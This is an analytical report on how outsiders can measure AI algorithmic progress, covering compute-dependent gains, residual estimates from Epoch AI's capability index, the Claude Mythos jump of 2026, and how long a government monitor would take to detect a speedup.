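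The two studies agree that, at small scale, changes to the recipe after the first transformers give only a single-digit factor of improvement. The roughly threefold gap between 6,930× and 22,000× is weak evidence about data, because both figures are based on loss.

### Sorting improvements by their need for compute

If some improvements work at any scale and others need large runs, a list of each kind would be very useful to a government. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort improvements this way. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps large models but does little for small ones or harms them. They classed the transformer (a 20–50× gain) and mixture of experts (7–11×) as compute-dependent, and layer normalisation and rotary encoding (about 1.7× each)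 as compute-independent. Most of these figures come from the papers that introduced the methods, so they may well be too high.

The team then tested several of the methods in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of these methods came from the dependent group. They reduce the computation or memory needed for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to others. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and the gain is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the altered model needed.

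| Change | Group | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

These results only weakly support the framework, though Sanderson and colleagues take them as confirmation. The combined gain from the supposedly independent changes fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. The dependent changes stopped doing harm but never produced a gain. The entry for sparse attention in the larger model also conflicts with the team's other data. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the plain model (3.418 versus 3.542), so by the team's definition its gain should be at least 1. Two model sizes are also too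 few to establish a trend.

The team concludes that limits on hardware cannot stop progress, because developers would keep finding compute-independent improvements. That seems right, though 1.80× is not a lot of progress. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, a member of the team, guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, and argues that access to large amounts of compute is therefore a big advantage in research.

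Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though only a few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that an experiment on a few hundred H100 chips is small next to a full training run today but would have been enormous a few years earlier, and may be big enough to reveal an improvement that depends on scale. If so, tracking only the largest training runs would miss much of the compute that drives algorithmic research.

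### What the headline rates mix together

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, starts from three well-known estimates that seem to agree. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4× a year. A study of the cost of using models found efficiency gains of around 3× a year. Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence because the three figures measure different things. He thinks the first comes mostly from models getting bigger. The third is about running models, not training them, and he attributes it mainly to small models that learn from ever better large ones. He thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

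The essay's explanation of Amodei's figure is the most relevant to measurement. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% utilisation. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5× gain from better algorithms. But training compute already depends on utilisation, so an outsider who multiplies the company's compute growth by its reported algorithmic gain counts the same 1.5× twice. New chips that handle less precise numbers cause a similar problem. Using them without harming the model takes clever software, but an outsider would normally credit the saving to hardware.

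FlashAttention, a method that moves data around a chip more efficiently, cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 in the larger model that Sanderson and colleagues tested, while leaving the number of FLOP needed almost unchanged. Anyone who measures efficiency in FLOP rather than chip-hours would miss this 1.5× gain.

Byrnes also applies his categories to nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. His tentative breakdown is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that suits the hardware better and 8× from better data. He chose these guesses to match the total, and other combinations would fit just as well, so the fall in cost alone is weak evidence of how much each factor contributed.

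One reader of the essay pointed out that utilisation in well-documented large runs has stayed between about 30% and 55% since 2019, so this kind of engineering has mostly kept pace with growing clusters and added little beyond that. Byrnes revised that part of the essay. The same reader listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including the Muon optimiser, which he credits with a gain of about 2×. A member of Gundlach's team answered that the paper set out to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate, which ends in 2023, and deliberately leaves out later inventions.

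Another reader defended the statistical method, arguing that Ho and colleagues had small and large models from the same years, so the fit should have shown it if algorithms had really stopped improving after 2018. This is fair in principle, but Ho and colleagues fitted a single set of exponents to LSTMs and transformers together, and they had little data at the scales where the two differ most. Byrnes replied that he was only saying their result is easy to misread, not accusing them of a mistake. He agrees that later models are much better than earlier ones with the same compute, partly because of data.

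### Algorithmic progress that needs more hardware

Some of what researchers record as algorithmic progress therefore appears only when hardware grows. This could mislead a government looking for a software-led acceleration. If a company moves from a 10²⁵ to a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within a year, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 2.4×, compared with about 1.7× in a year of ordinary compute growth, assuming the fitted curves hold at that scale. A monitor with an old baseline would see faster algorithmic progress when the company had only bought more chips. A baseline that uses the company's recent methods reduces this error, but someone has to keep updating it and retraining the older methods at larger scales.

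Scale dependence also changes the case for limits on compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability was thought to fall threefold each year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, a cap alone would stay effective for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research. Slowing algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow would be hard, because larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. For example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

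The past rate is a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. It could be too high, because progress at constant compute was slower than the headline figures suggest. It could also be too low, because the largest runs may have made new improvements possible that nobody has looked for yet, and automated researchers might find them quickly without more chips. Small retraining experiments cannot rule this out. They are also limited to published recipes and datasets, and the companies with the most advanced models keep theirs secret.

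## Inferring algorithmic progress in closed models: the case of Claude Mythos

Outsiders can't retrain closed models or fit a scaling law to them, but they can test a finished model and estimate how much computation went into it. If it outscores earlier models by more than the extra computation explains, they credit the rest to algorithms. Economists similarly measure productivity growth as a residual, the growth in output that more labour and capital don't explain.

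Comparing two models this way takes four steps:

1. Score both models on a common scale.
2. Convert the difference in score into a rise in effective compute.
3. Estimate how much training compute rose.
4. Divide the rise in effective compute by the rise in training compute.

The result of the division is the algorithmic gain. Since this gain is whatever the first three steps leave unexplained, an error in any of them makes algorithmic progress look larger or smaller than it was.

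### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Models have often taken different tests, and most tests soon become too easy to distinguish the best models. The ECI addresses both problems by estimating the ability of every model together with the difficulty of every test, of which there are 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Suppose models X and Y took an easy test, and Y and Z took a hard one. Y's two results show how much harder the hard test is, which lets Epoch AI compare X with Z.

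The formula comes from educational testing, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (S − D)))

S is the model's ability (its ECI score), D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and α is how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. A model should score 50% when S equals D. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

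The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses only test scores, not release dates or training compute, which is important for attribution because the index doesn't assume how much compute contributes. Scores are less certain at the top, where few tests are hard enough. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

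### From points to effective compute

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues assume that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C. With base-10 logarithms, that is

S = p × log₁₀ C + b

where p is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the methods. If ability rises by ΔS points, effective compute has risen by a factor of 10^(ΔS/p).

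Estimating p requires a family of models that differ in compute but not in methods. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the version with 70 billion parameters took ten times as much compute as the one with 7 billion, and it scored 15 points higher in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 13.6 points higher, or 8 points per tenfold increase. An 8-point gap between two models therefore means 3.4 times as much effective compute on the Llama 2 slope and 10 times as much on the Llama 3.1 slope.

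This disagreement also affects estimates of the yearly rate. Using their own 2025 scores, Ho and colleagues found that algorithms improved 4× a year with the slope from Llama 2 and 20× a year with the slope from Llama 3.1. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to drop it, so they averaged the slopes of three Llama families and got 6×.

None of the models in these families scores above 129 on the current index, and none is a reasoning model, so applying their slopes to models that score around 160 is a long extrapolation. The equation also assumes that better methods raise b without changing p, which rules out the scale-dependent gains described in the previous section.

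### Estimating training compute from outside

Compute figures are much scarcer for closed models than for open ones, especially recent models, as the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes. Outsiders have to work from indirect clues:

- **Chips and power.** A data centre's electricity supply, divided by the power each chip needs, gives a rough number of chips. It doesn't show how many of them worked on one training run, or for how long.
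- **Spending.** Dividing a training budget by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours. At $2 an hour for an H100, the rental price that Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives for early 2026, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Price and speed.** Larger models usually cost more to use and produce text more slowly. But a company can also charge more because demand is high, and even an accurate guess at a model's size leaves the amount of training data unknown.

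These estimates can be far off. In early 2025, Anthropic corrected a published article about Claude Sonnet 3.7, saying that it would not count the model as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of 10²⁶.

Because algorithmic progress is estimated as a residual, any error in the compute estimate changes it. Suppose effective compute rose 30× between two models, and the evidence on chips and spending allows a rise in training compute of 3× to 10×. The algorithmic gain is then between 3× and 10×, which is one-third to two-thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The 30× is uncertain too. If the true figure could be as low as 10× or as high as 90×, the algorithmic gain could be anything from 1× (no progress) to 30×.

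### The jump of spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a chart of AECI, an internal version of the ECI that relies mostly on Anthropic's own benchmarks. Anthropic published the scores only in this chart, so outsiders had to read the values off it, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes.

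*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, puts Mythos's score at about 161 and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, at about 153. Anthropic's best score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so an 8-point gain would normally have taken about six months. The title's figure of over eight months comes from Anthropic's calculation that its trend had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times steeper, depending on where the break falls. Anthropic warns that Mythos's score has large error bars because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model.

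The jump looks smaller on the public scale. Todd cites an outside conversion that puts Mythos at about 161 on the public ECI, but adds that this is probably a little too high. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models from any company was at about 159.5 that week, with a 90% range of roughly 156.5 to 164. Opus 4.6 was about two points below the line when it came out. So Mythos may have been a large improvement for Anthropic while staying close to the industry trend. But the conversion starts from Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't an independent measurement.

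It is unclear how much of the jump came from compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ FLOP to train Mythos, based on the company's total supply of computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute would predict. Even if Greenblatt is right, the residual method needs the ratio of Mythos's training compute to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, for which there is no reliable public figure.

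There are other signs that Mythos was unusually big. Leaked information described a new class of models called Capybara, larger and more capable than the Opus class. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as Opus, which Todd takes as a hint that it was about five times larger. Training a model five times larger would have taken 5× as much compute with the same amount of data, or 25× if Anthropic had increased the data in proportion.

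The table shows the residual for several possible rises in compute, assuming that Mythos scored 6 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public scale. That difference corresponds to a 2.5× rise in effective compute on the Llama 2 slope and a 5.6× rise on the Llama 3.1 slope.

| Assumed rise in training compute | Algorithmic gain, Llama 2 slope | Algorithmic gain, Llama 3.1 slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× | 2.8× |
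| 5× | 0.5× | 1.1× |
| 10× | 0.25× | 0.6× |

A gain below 1× would mean that Anthropic's methods got worse in two months, which is hard to believe. So if compute did rise five- or tenfold, it is more likely that either the slopes are wrong for such large models or the scores are wrong. If compute only doubled, the same scores are consistent with anything from a modest algorithmic gain to a very large one.

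### What outsiders could not rule out

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It shared some of those details with external reviewers.

This statement is about whether people or AI systems produced the advances. It doesn't separate the effect of better methods on the jump from that of a larger training run. The phrase "gains we can identify" also leaves open how much of the jump those gains explain.

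Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, provides better evidence that size mattered. It came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was on the company's old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi concludes that Mythos was above the line because of its extra size. This is a good argument, since a new method that worked for models of every size should have lifted Opus 4.7 too. But Anthropic may have developed the method too late to use it in Opus 4.7, or the method may help only very large models.

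Todd considers four explanations for the jump:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating.
- Models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, which would keep progress fast.
- AI tools had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress sped up about threefold.

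He finds the first two most plausible but can't rule out any of them. He doubts the last mainly because Anthropic's own staff had reported only about a twofold gain in their productivity from Opus 4.6, which would speed up overall progress by less than twofold.

The choice of benchmarks is another possible cause. Anthropic calls it the greatest uncertainty in its measurement, because a different reasonable set could make Mythos look stronger or weaker. The choice can even change which company is ahead. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering.

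A larger training run probably explains a good part of the Mythos jump, given the price, the leak and the ordinary result for Opus 4.7. A government that had only the public data in April 2026 could not have estimated how large that part was. The evidence would have looked much the same whether Anthropic had spent heavily on one big run or a software-led acceleration had begun. If the government had known the training compute of Mythos and Opus 4.6, it could have identified which row of the table applied.

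### Gains that end up in the residual

Reinforcement learning has made training compute harder to estimate. The approximation C ≈ 6ND covers only pretraining, and developers rarely disclose how much compute they use afterwards. Suppose a developer keeps pretraining compute fixed but raises reinforcement learning compute from a tenth of that amount to an equal amount. Total training compute rises 1.8×, but an outsider who counts only pretraining sees no change and mistakes the increase for a 1.8× algorithmic gain.

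Reinforcement learning was also a real and sudden improvement in method. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher. The residual method attributes that entire difference to algorithms, which is correct if the compute estimates are sound. Converting such a difference into a yearly rate is riskier. GPT-5 also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, but used about a fifth of the training compute. As Ho and colleagues point out, a careless analyst could compound that fivefold difference over twelve months and infer an algorithmic gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, a year. Most of the difference must reflect choices that the two companies had made well before that month.

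Distillation and synthetic data also hide the compute spent on the older model that the new one learns from. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their main analysis, but companies often don't disclose which models are distilled. Including the known ones changed the estimate only from 6× to 5× a year, though this check can't correct for unreported distillation. Anthropic trained Mythos partly on synthetic data from other models, so the FLOP in its final training run would understate the compute behind it.

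A model can also score higher by using more computation on each question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among models that offered the best score for their price, progress was about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed. The effect was smaller on mathematics and programming tests. AECI doesn't remove it, because Anthropic uses each model's highest-scoring setting.

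Companies may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models did better on the reported ones by about two and a half months' worth of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large. The test would not detect training on many tasks of the same general type as the benchmarks, because that could raise scores on both groups.

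### Current estimates of the yearly rate

*The Price of Progress* avoids the problem of secret training runs by studying what models cost to use. Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Among the models that offered the best value, this cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on a mathematics test.

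Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked only at models with downloadable parameters. Any hosting company can offer these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. The yearly fall was then 4.6× on the science test and 4.7× on the mathematics test. Hardware for a fixed level of performance was getting about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.43 leaves 3.2× and 3.3×, given in the abstract as "about 3× a year".

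The figure depends heavily on which models the team included. With all the downloadable models, instead of only the best-value ones, the result was 1.9× for mathematics and 0.85× for science, and the science result would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. The figure also includes gains from distillation, and it measures the computation needed to run a model, not to train one. Correcting for hardware would also need care in 2026, since Todd reports that the price of computing power rose 30% in four months after years of decline.

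| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families | Residual from benchmark scores and training compute |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) | Personal best guess for all stages of training |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 1.4× to 7.9× (90% intervals combined) | Cost of running downloadable models |
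| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 4× | – | Guess by the head of a leading developer |

Anson Ho's figure is the highest, partly because he tries to include post-training, which the published estimates capture poorly. In a simpler comparison, Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

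The newest scores don't narrow the range much. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. On the two Llama slopes, effective compute grew between 8× and 57× a year. If training compute kept growing about 4.2× a year, algorithms improved between 2× and 14× a year. A government couldn't use these estimates to tell whether the pace of algorithmic progress had doubled from 3× to 6× a year, because both numbers fall inside that range and inside every range in the table.

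## How soon a speedup would show in public data

One model above the trend, such as Mythos, is weak evidence of a speedup, but several in a row are stronger evidence. A government could track a public measure of capability and check whether it starts to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, applied this test to four measures and found strong evidence of a speedup in three. The speedup began in 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

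### Four measures and eight curves

The four measures were:

- the ECI;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has an even chance of completing;
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark.

Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. It then fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure. In the formulas below, t is time in years and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

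| Trend | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | Can change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
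| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early models, checked its errors over the following six months, added one more model and repeated this. On the three measures that sped up, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves with a steadily increasing pace predicted nearly as well, though, so the data can't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

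WeirdML V2 showed no speedup, and a single straight line fitted it best. One possible reason is that the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which recent training hasn't targeted. Another is that the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a speedup. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

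### Finding the break

A piecewise-linear fit with joined segments has the form

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Progress runs at b points a year before the break at t₀ and at b + c afterwards. An analyst who knows t₀ can estimate b and c by ordinary regression. Otherwise, the usual method is to try many dates and keep the one that gives the smallest errors. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates on 17 record-setting models and chose 8 April 2024.

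| Analysis | Measure | Break | Pace before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Precursor of the ECI | April 2024 | 0.35 and 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 and 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | ECI, split by type of model | First reasoning models, September 2024 | 6 and 14 points a year | 2.2 |
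| Epoch AI | METR time horizon | October 2024 | – | 1.4 |

The date is much less certain than "8 April" suggests. When Epoch AI refitted the line to random resamples of its data, the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio. The evidence that there was a break was decent. AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, favoured the broken line by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 respectively. But both scores counted the break date as one ordinary parameter, which probably understates how easily a search over 5,000 dates can fit a bend to random noise.

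The risk of overfitting is greatest at the end of the series, where two or three models can determine the second slope. Epoch AI excluded the first and last tenth of the dates for this reason. Testing predictions on later data also guards against overfitting, but it can't be done for a break that started last month, because the later data don't exist yet.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to measure the risk of false alarms. Their detector fits a broken line and raises an alarm if the second slope exceeds the first by a set factor. It usually caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months. When there was no speedup, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a speedup had begun, and the detector never missed one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. The team recommends the detector as a prompt for further investigation,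 not as proof.

The estimate of two to three months is also optimistic. A typical simulation had about 60 models a year and a pace that changed on a single day, but Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations might be more gradual. On the real data, their detector found the 2024 break but raised no alarm, because its ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2. Analysts took much longer than three months to notice this break. METR suggested in March 2025 that progress might have sped up, 11 months after the date of the break in Epoch AI's fit, and that fit used data from 20 months after the break.

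### The time-horizon trend

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives it more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which means the curve gives GPT-5 a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

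METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3× a year. It also suggested that growth had sped up in 2024, but based this on only six models. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's 2026 update, reports that the new estimates confirm the speedup. The horizon doubled about every 4 months across models from 2024 and 2025, and every 3 months across models from 2025 alone. The essay summarises this as a doubling time of 3.5 months, or roughly 10× growth a year.

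The time horizon and the ECI support each other less than their agreement suggests, because both include many programming tasks. If companies trained their models especially hard on programming, both measures would rise faster. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

The series is also running out of difficult tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Todd estimated that Mythos would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, though the longest task in the set takes 30. He suggested watching the 80% horizon, which is much shorter (about one hour for Opus 4.6, compared with 14 hours at 50%). But the two horizons can show different trends. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that after OpenAI's o3, the 80% horizon seemed to return to its earlier, slower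 pace, while the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown.

### How long a monitor would wait

A simple calculation with assumed numbers gives a rough idea of how long a speedup in algorithms specifically would take to show in public data. It does not estimate any real detector's performance. Suppose a government uses capability scores and training compute to calculate the algorithmic efficiency of each record-setting model. Suppose also that it knows the old trend exactly and the date on which the pace may have changed. It measures how far each new model lies above the old trend, then fits a line through those distances, starting from zero at that date.

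Let σ be the noise in each model's efficiency, m the number of models a year and T the number of years since the break. The standard error of the fitted slope is σ divided by the square root of the sum of t² over all the new models. For evenly spaced models that sum is about mT³/3, so

standard error ≈ σ/√(mT³/3)

The cube means that waiting helps a lot, because later models add to the count and also lie further from the old line.

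Now let algorithmic progress rise from 3× to 9× a year. On a logarithmic scale the pace doubles, from 0.48 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The change is 0.48. Take m = 6, which is close to the record in Epoch AI's September 2026 data: 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months and 10 non-reasoning ones in two years. The government announces a speedup when the fitted change reaches two standard errors. Setting 0.48 equal to twice the standard error and solving for T gives

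T³ = 12σ²/(m × 0.48²)

If σ is 0.3 orders of magnitude, meaning that a typical efficiency estimate is off by a factor of two, the wait is about 11 months. If developers report their training compute and this cuts σ to 0.1 (a factor of about 1.26), the wait is about 5 months. Only two or three new models would be out by then, so the formula is very approximate.

Even these waits are too short for reliable detection. At the end of each wait, the true change equals two standard errors, and the estimate is as likely to fall below that threshold as above it. The government would therefore detect the speedup only about half the time (50% power). In the table below, each row after the first changes one of the first row's assumptions.

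| Assumption | Wait if σ = 0.3 | Wait if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend and break date known, 50% power | 11 months | 5 months |
| 80% power | 14 months | 7 months |
| Old trend estimated from only two earlier years | 21 months | 7 months |
| Fit also allows for a one-time jump at the break | 18 months | 8 months |

Requiring 80% power and estimating the old trend from two years of data together lengthen the waits to about 34 and 9 months. Not knowing the break date also lengthens them, because searching over many dates requires a stricter threshold than two standard errors. A threshold of three would lengthen the waits in the first row to about 15 and 7 months.

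Even with reported compute, σ might not fall to 0.1, because benchmark scores are noisy too. The record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data typically lie a little more than one ECI point from the trend line. That is 0.08 to 0.14 orders of magnitude of effective compute, based on the two Llama slopes from the previous section. So a σ of 0.1 is plausible, but only if all other errors are small.

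Without compute figures, the government would have only the capability trend, where the same change is harder to see. If training compute keeps growing about 4.2× a year, a rise in algorithmic progress from 3× to 9× a year increases the growth of effective compute by 43% on a logarithmic scale. The ECI would then rise about 20 points a year instead of 14. Epoch AI publishes a band that should contain the next record-setting score 90% of the time. If the ECI had started rising 20 points a year in June 2026, typical new records would have stayed inside the band for well over a year. Even at 28 points a year, double the original rate, they would have taken about five months to leave it. The increase to 20 points a year could equally result from training compute growing 12.5× a year while algorithmic progress stayed at 3×.

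### A jump or a new slope

A new method may raise efficiency once and leave the later pace unchanged. Suppose efficiency doubles on the day of the break, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and then grows at the old rate. If the fitted line is forced to start from the old trend, the jump shows up as extra slope, equal to 1.5 × 0.3/T. After 11 months this is 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, almost exactly the change that the government in the example was looking for. After two years the extra slope is less than half as large. The earliest models are the most useful for telling a jump from a new slope, since a jump puts them well above the old line, while a new slope starts them close to it. But when σ is 0.3, the noise in a single model is as large as the jump.

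The 2024 speedup seems to have included both. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

The joined-line fits put the break in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. This may be because two joined segments can't show a jump in scores, so the fit has to start the steeper one early. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the older line in February 2024. There is also some evidence that the pace did change that spring. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 6.7 points in the next six months. But that comparison starts from GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval more than nine points wide, so the slow first period could be a fluke.

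The same problem arose with Mythos in 2026. Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. The next two models to set records in Epoch AI's data were GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. They were 1.6 and 0.5 points above the trend line, well inside the 90% band. Epoch AI included both models when fitting the line, which pulls it towards them, but they still give little support to the idea that a steeper industry-wide trend had begun with Mythos.

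A steeper slope can be temporary too. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster doubling mainly to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because that scaling can't continue once reinforcement learning takes a large share of their compute. The ECI showed no slowdown by June 2026. If one comes, the fast period will have left models with time horizons about ten times longer after two years than under the old trend. That gain could matter to a government as much as a permanent change, although extrapolating the faster trend would be a mistake.

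Averaging over a longer period helps protect against jumps. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines a threefold acceleration as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In that 2025 survey, the median probability of this happening before 2029 was 20% among eight AI forecasting experts and 8% among ten people with strong general forecasting records. A two-year window suits a forecasting question, but outsiders who relied on it would be slow to notice a speedup.

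### Models that outsiders see late or not at all

All these waits start when the models reach the public. If a company's methods improve in January and it releases the first model built with them in July, that adds six months. Releases are also uneven. After Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, none of the models that Epoch AI listed through mid-August set a new record, although Epoch's trend line rose by 2.5 points. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, about on the trend line, but until then an observer could easily have mistaken the gap for a slowdown.

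Testing takes more time. A METR evaluation needs at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR published the model's time horizon 11 weeks later, on 3 February 2026. METR also skips some models. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Only about six models a year set a record, so one missing result can delay detection of a speedup by months.

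A company can also use its best models internally without releasing them, and those are the models most likely to be speeding up its research. According to Globaia's summary of METR's later assessment inside Anthropic, METR found a larger speedup in AECI than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Similarly, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but the ECI trend stayed steady through June of that year.

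### Counting discoveries

If AI systems are speeding up research, new discoveries should appear more often, regardless of benchmark scores. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records from three fields and looked for changes in slope around January 2026.

In cybersecurity, disclosures of vulnerabilities had sped up sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 by early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. These counts depend on how hard people look, and companies were spending heavily on the search. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed grew by 45%, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by only 10%.

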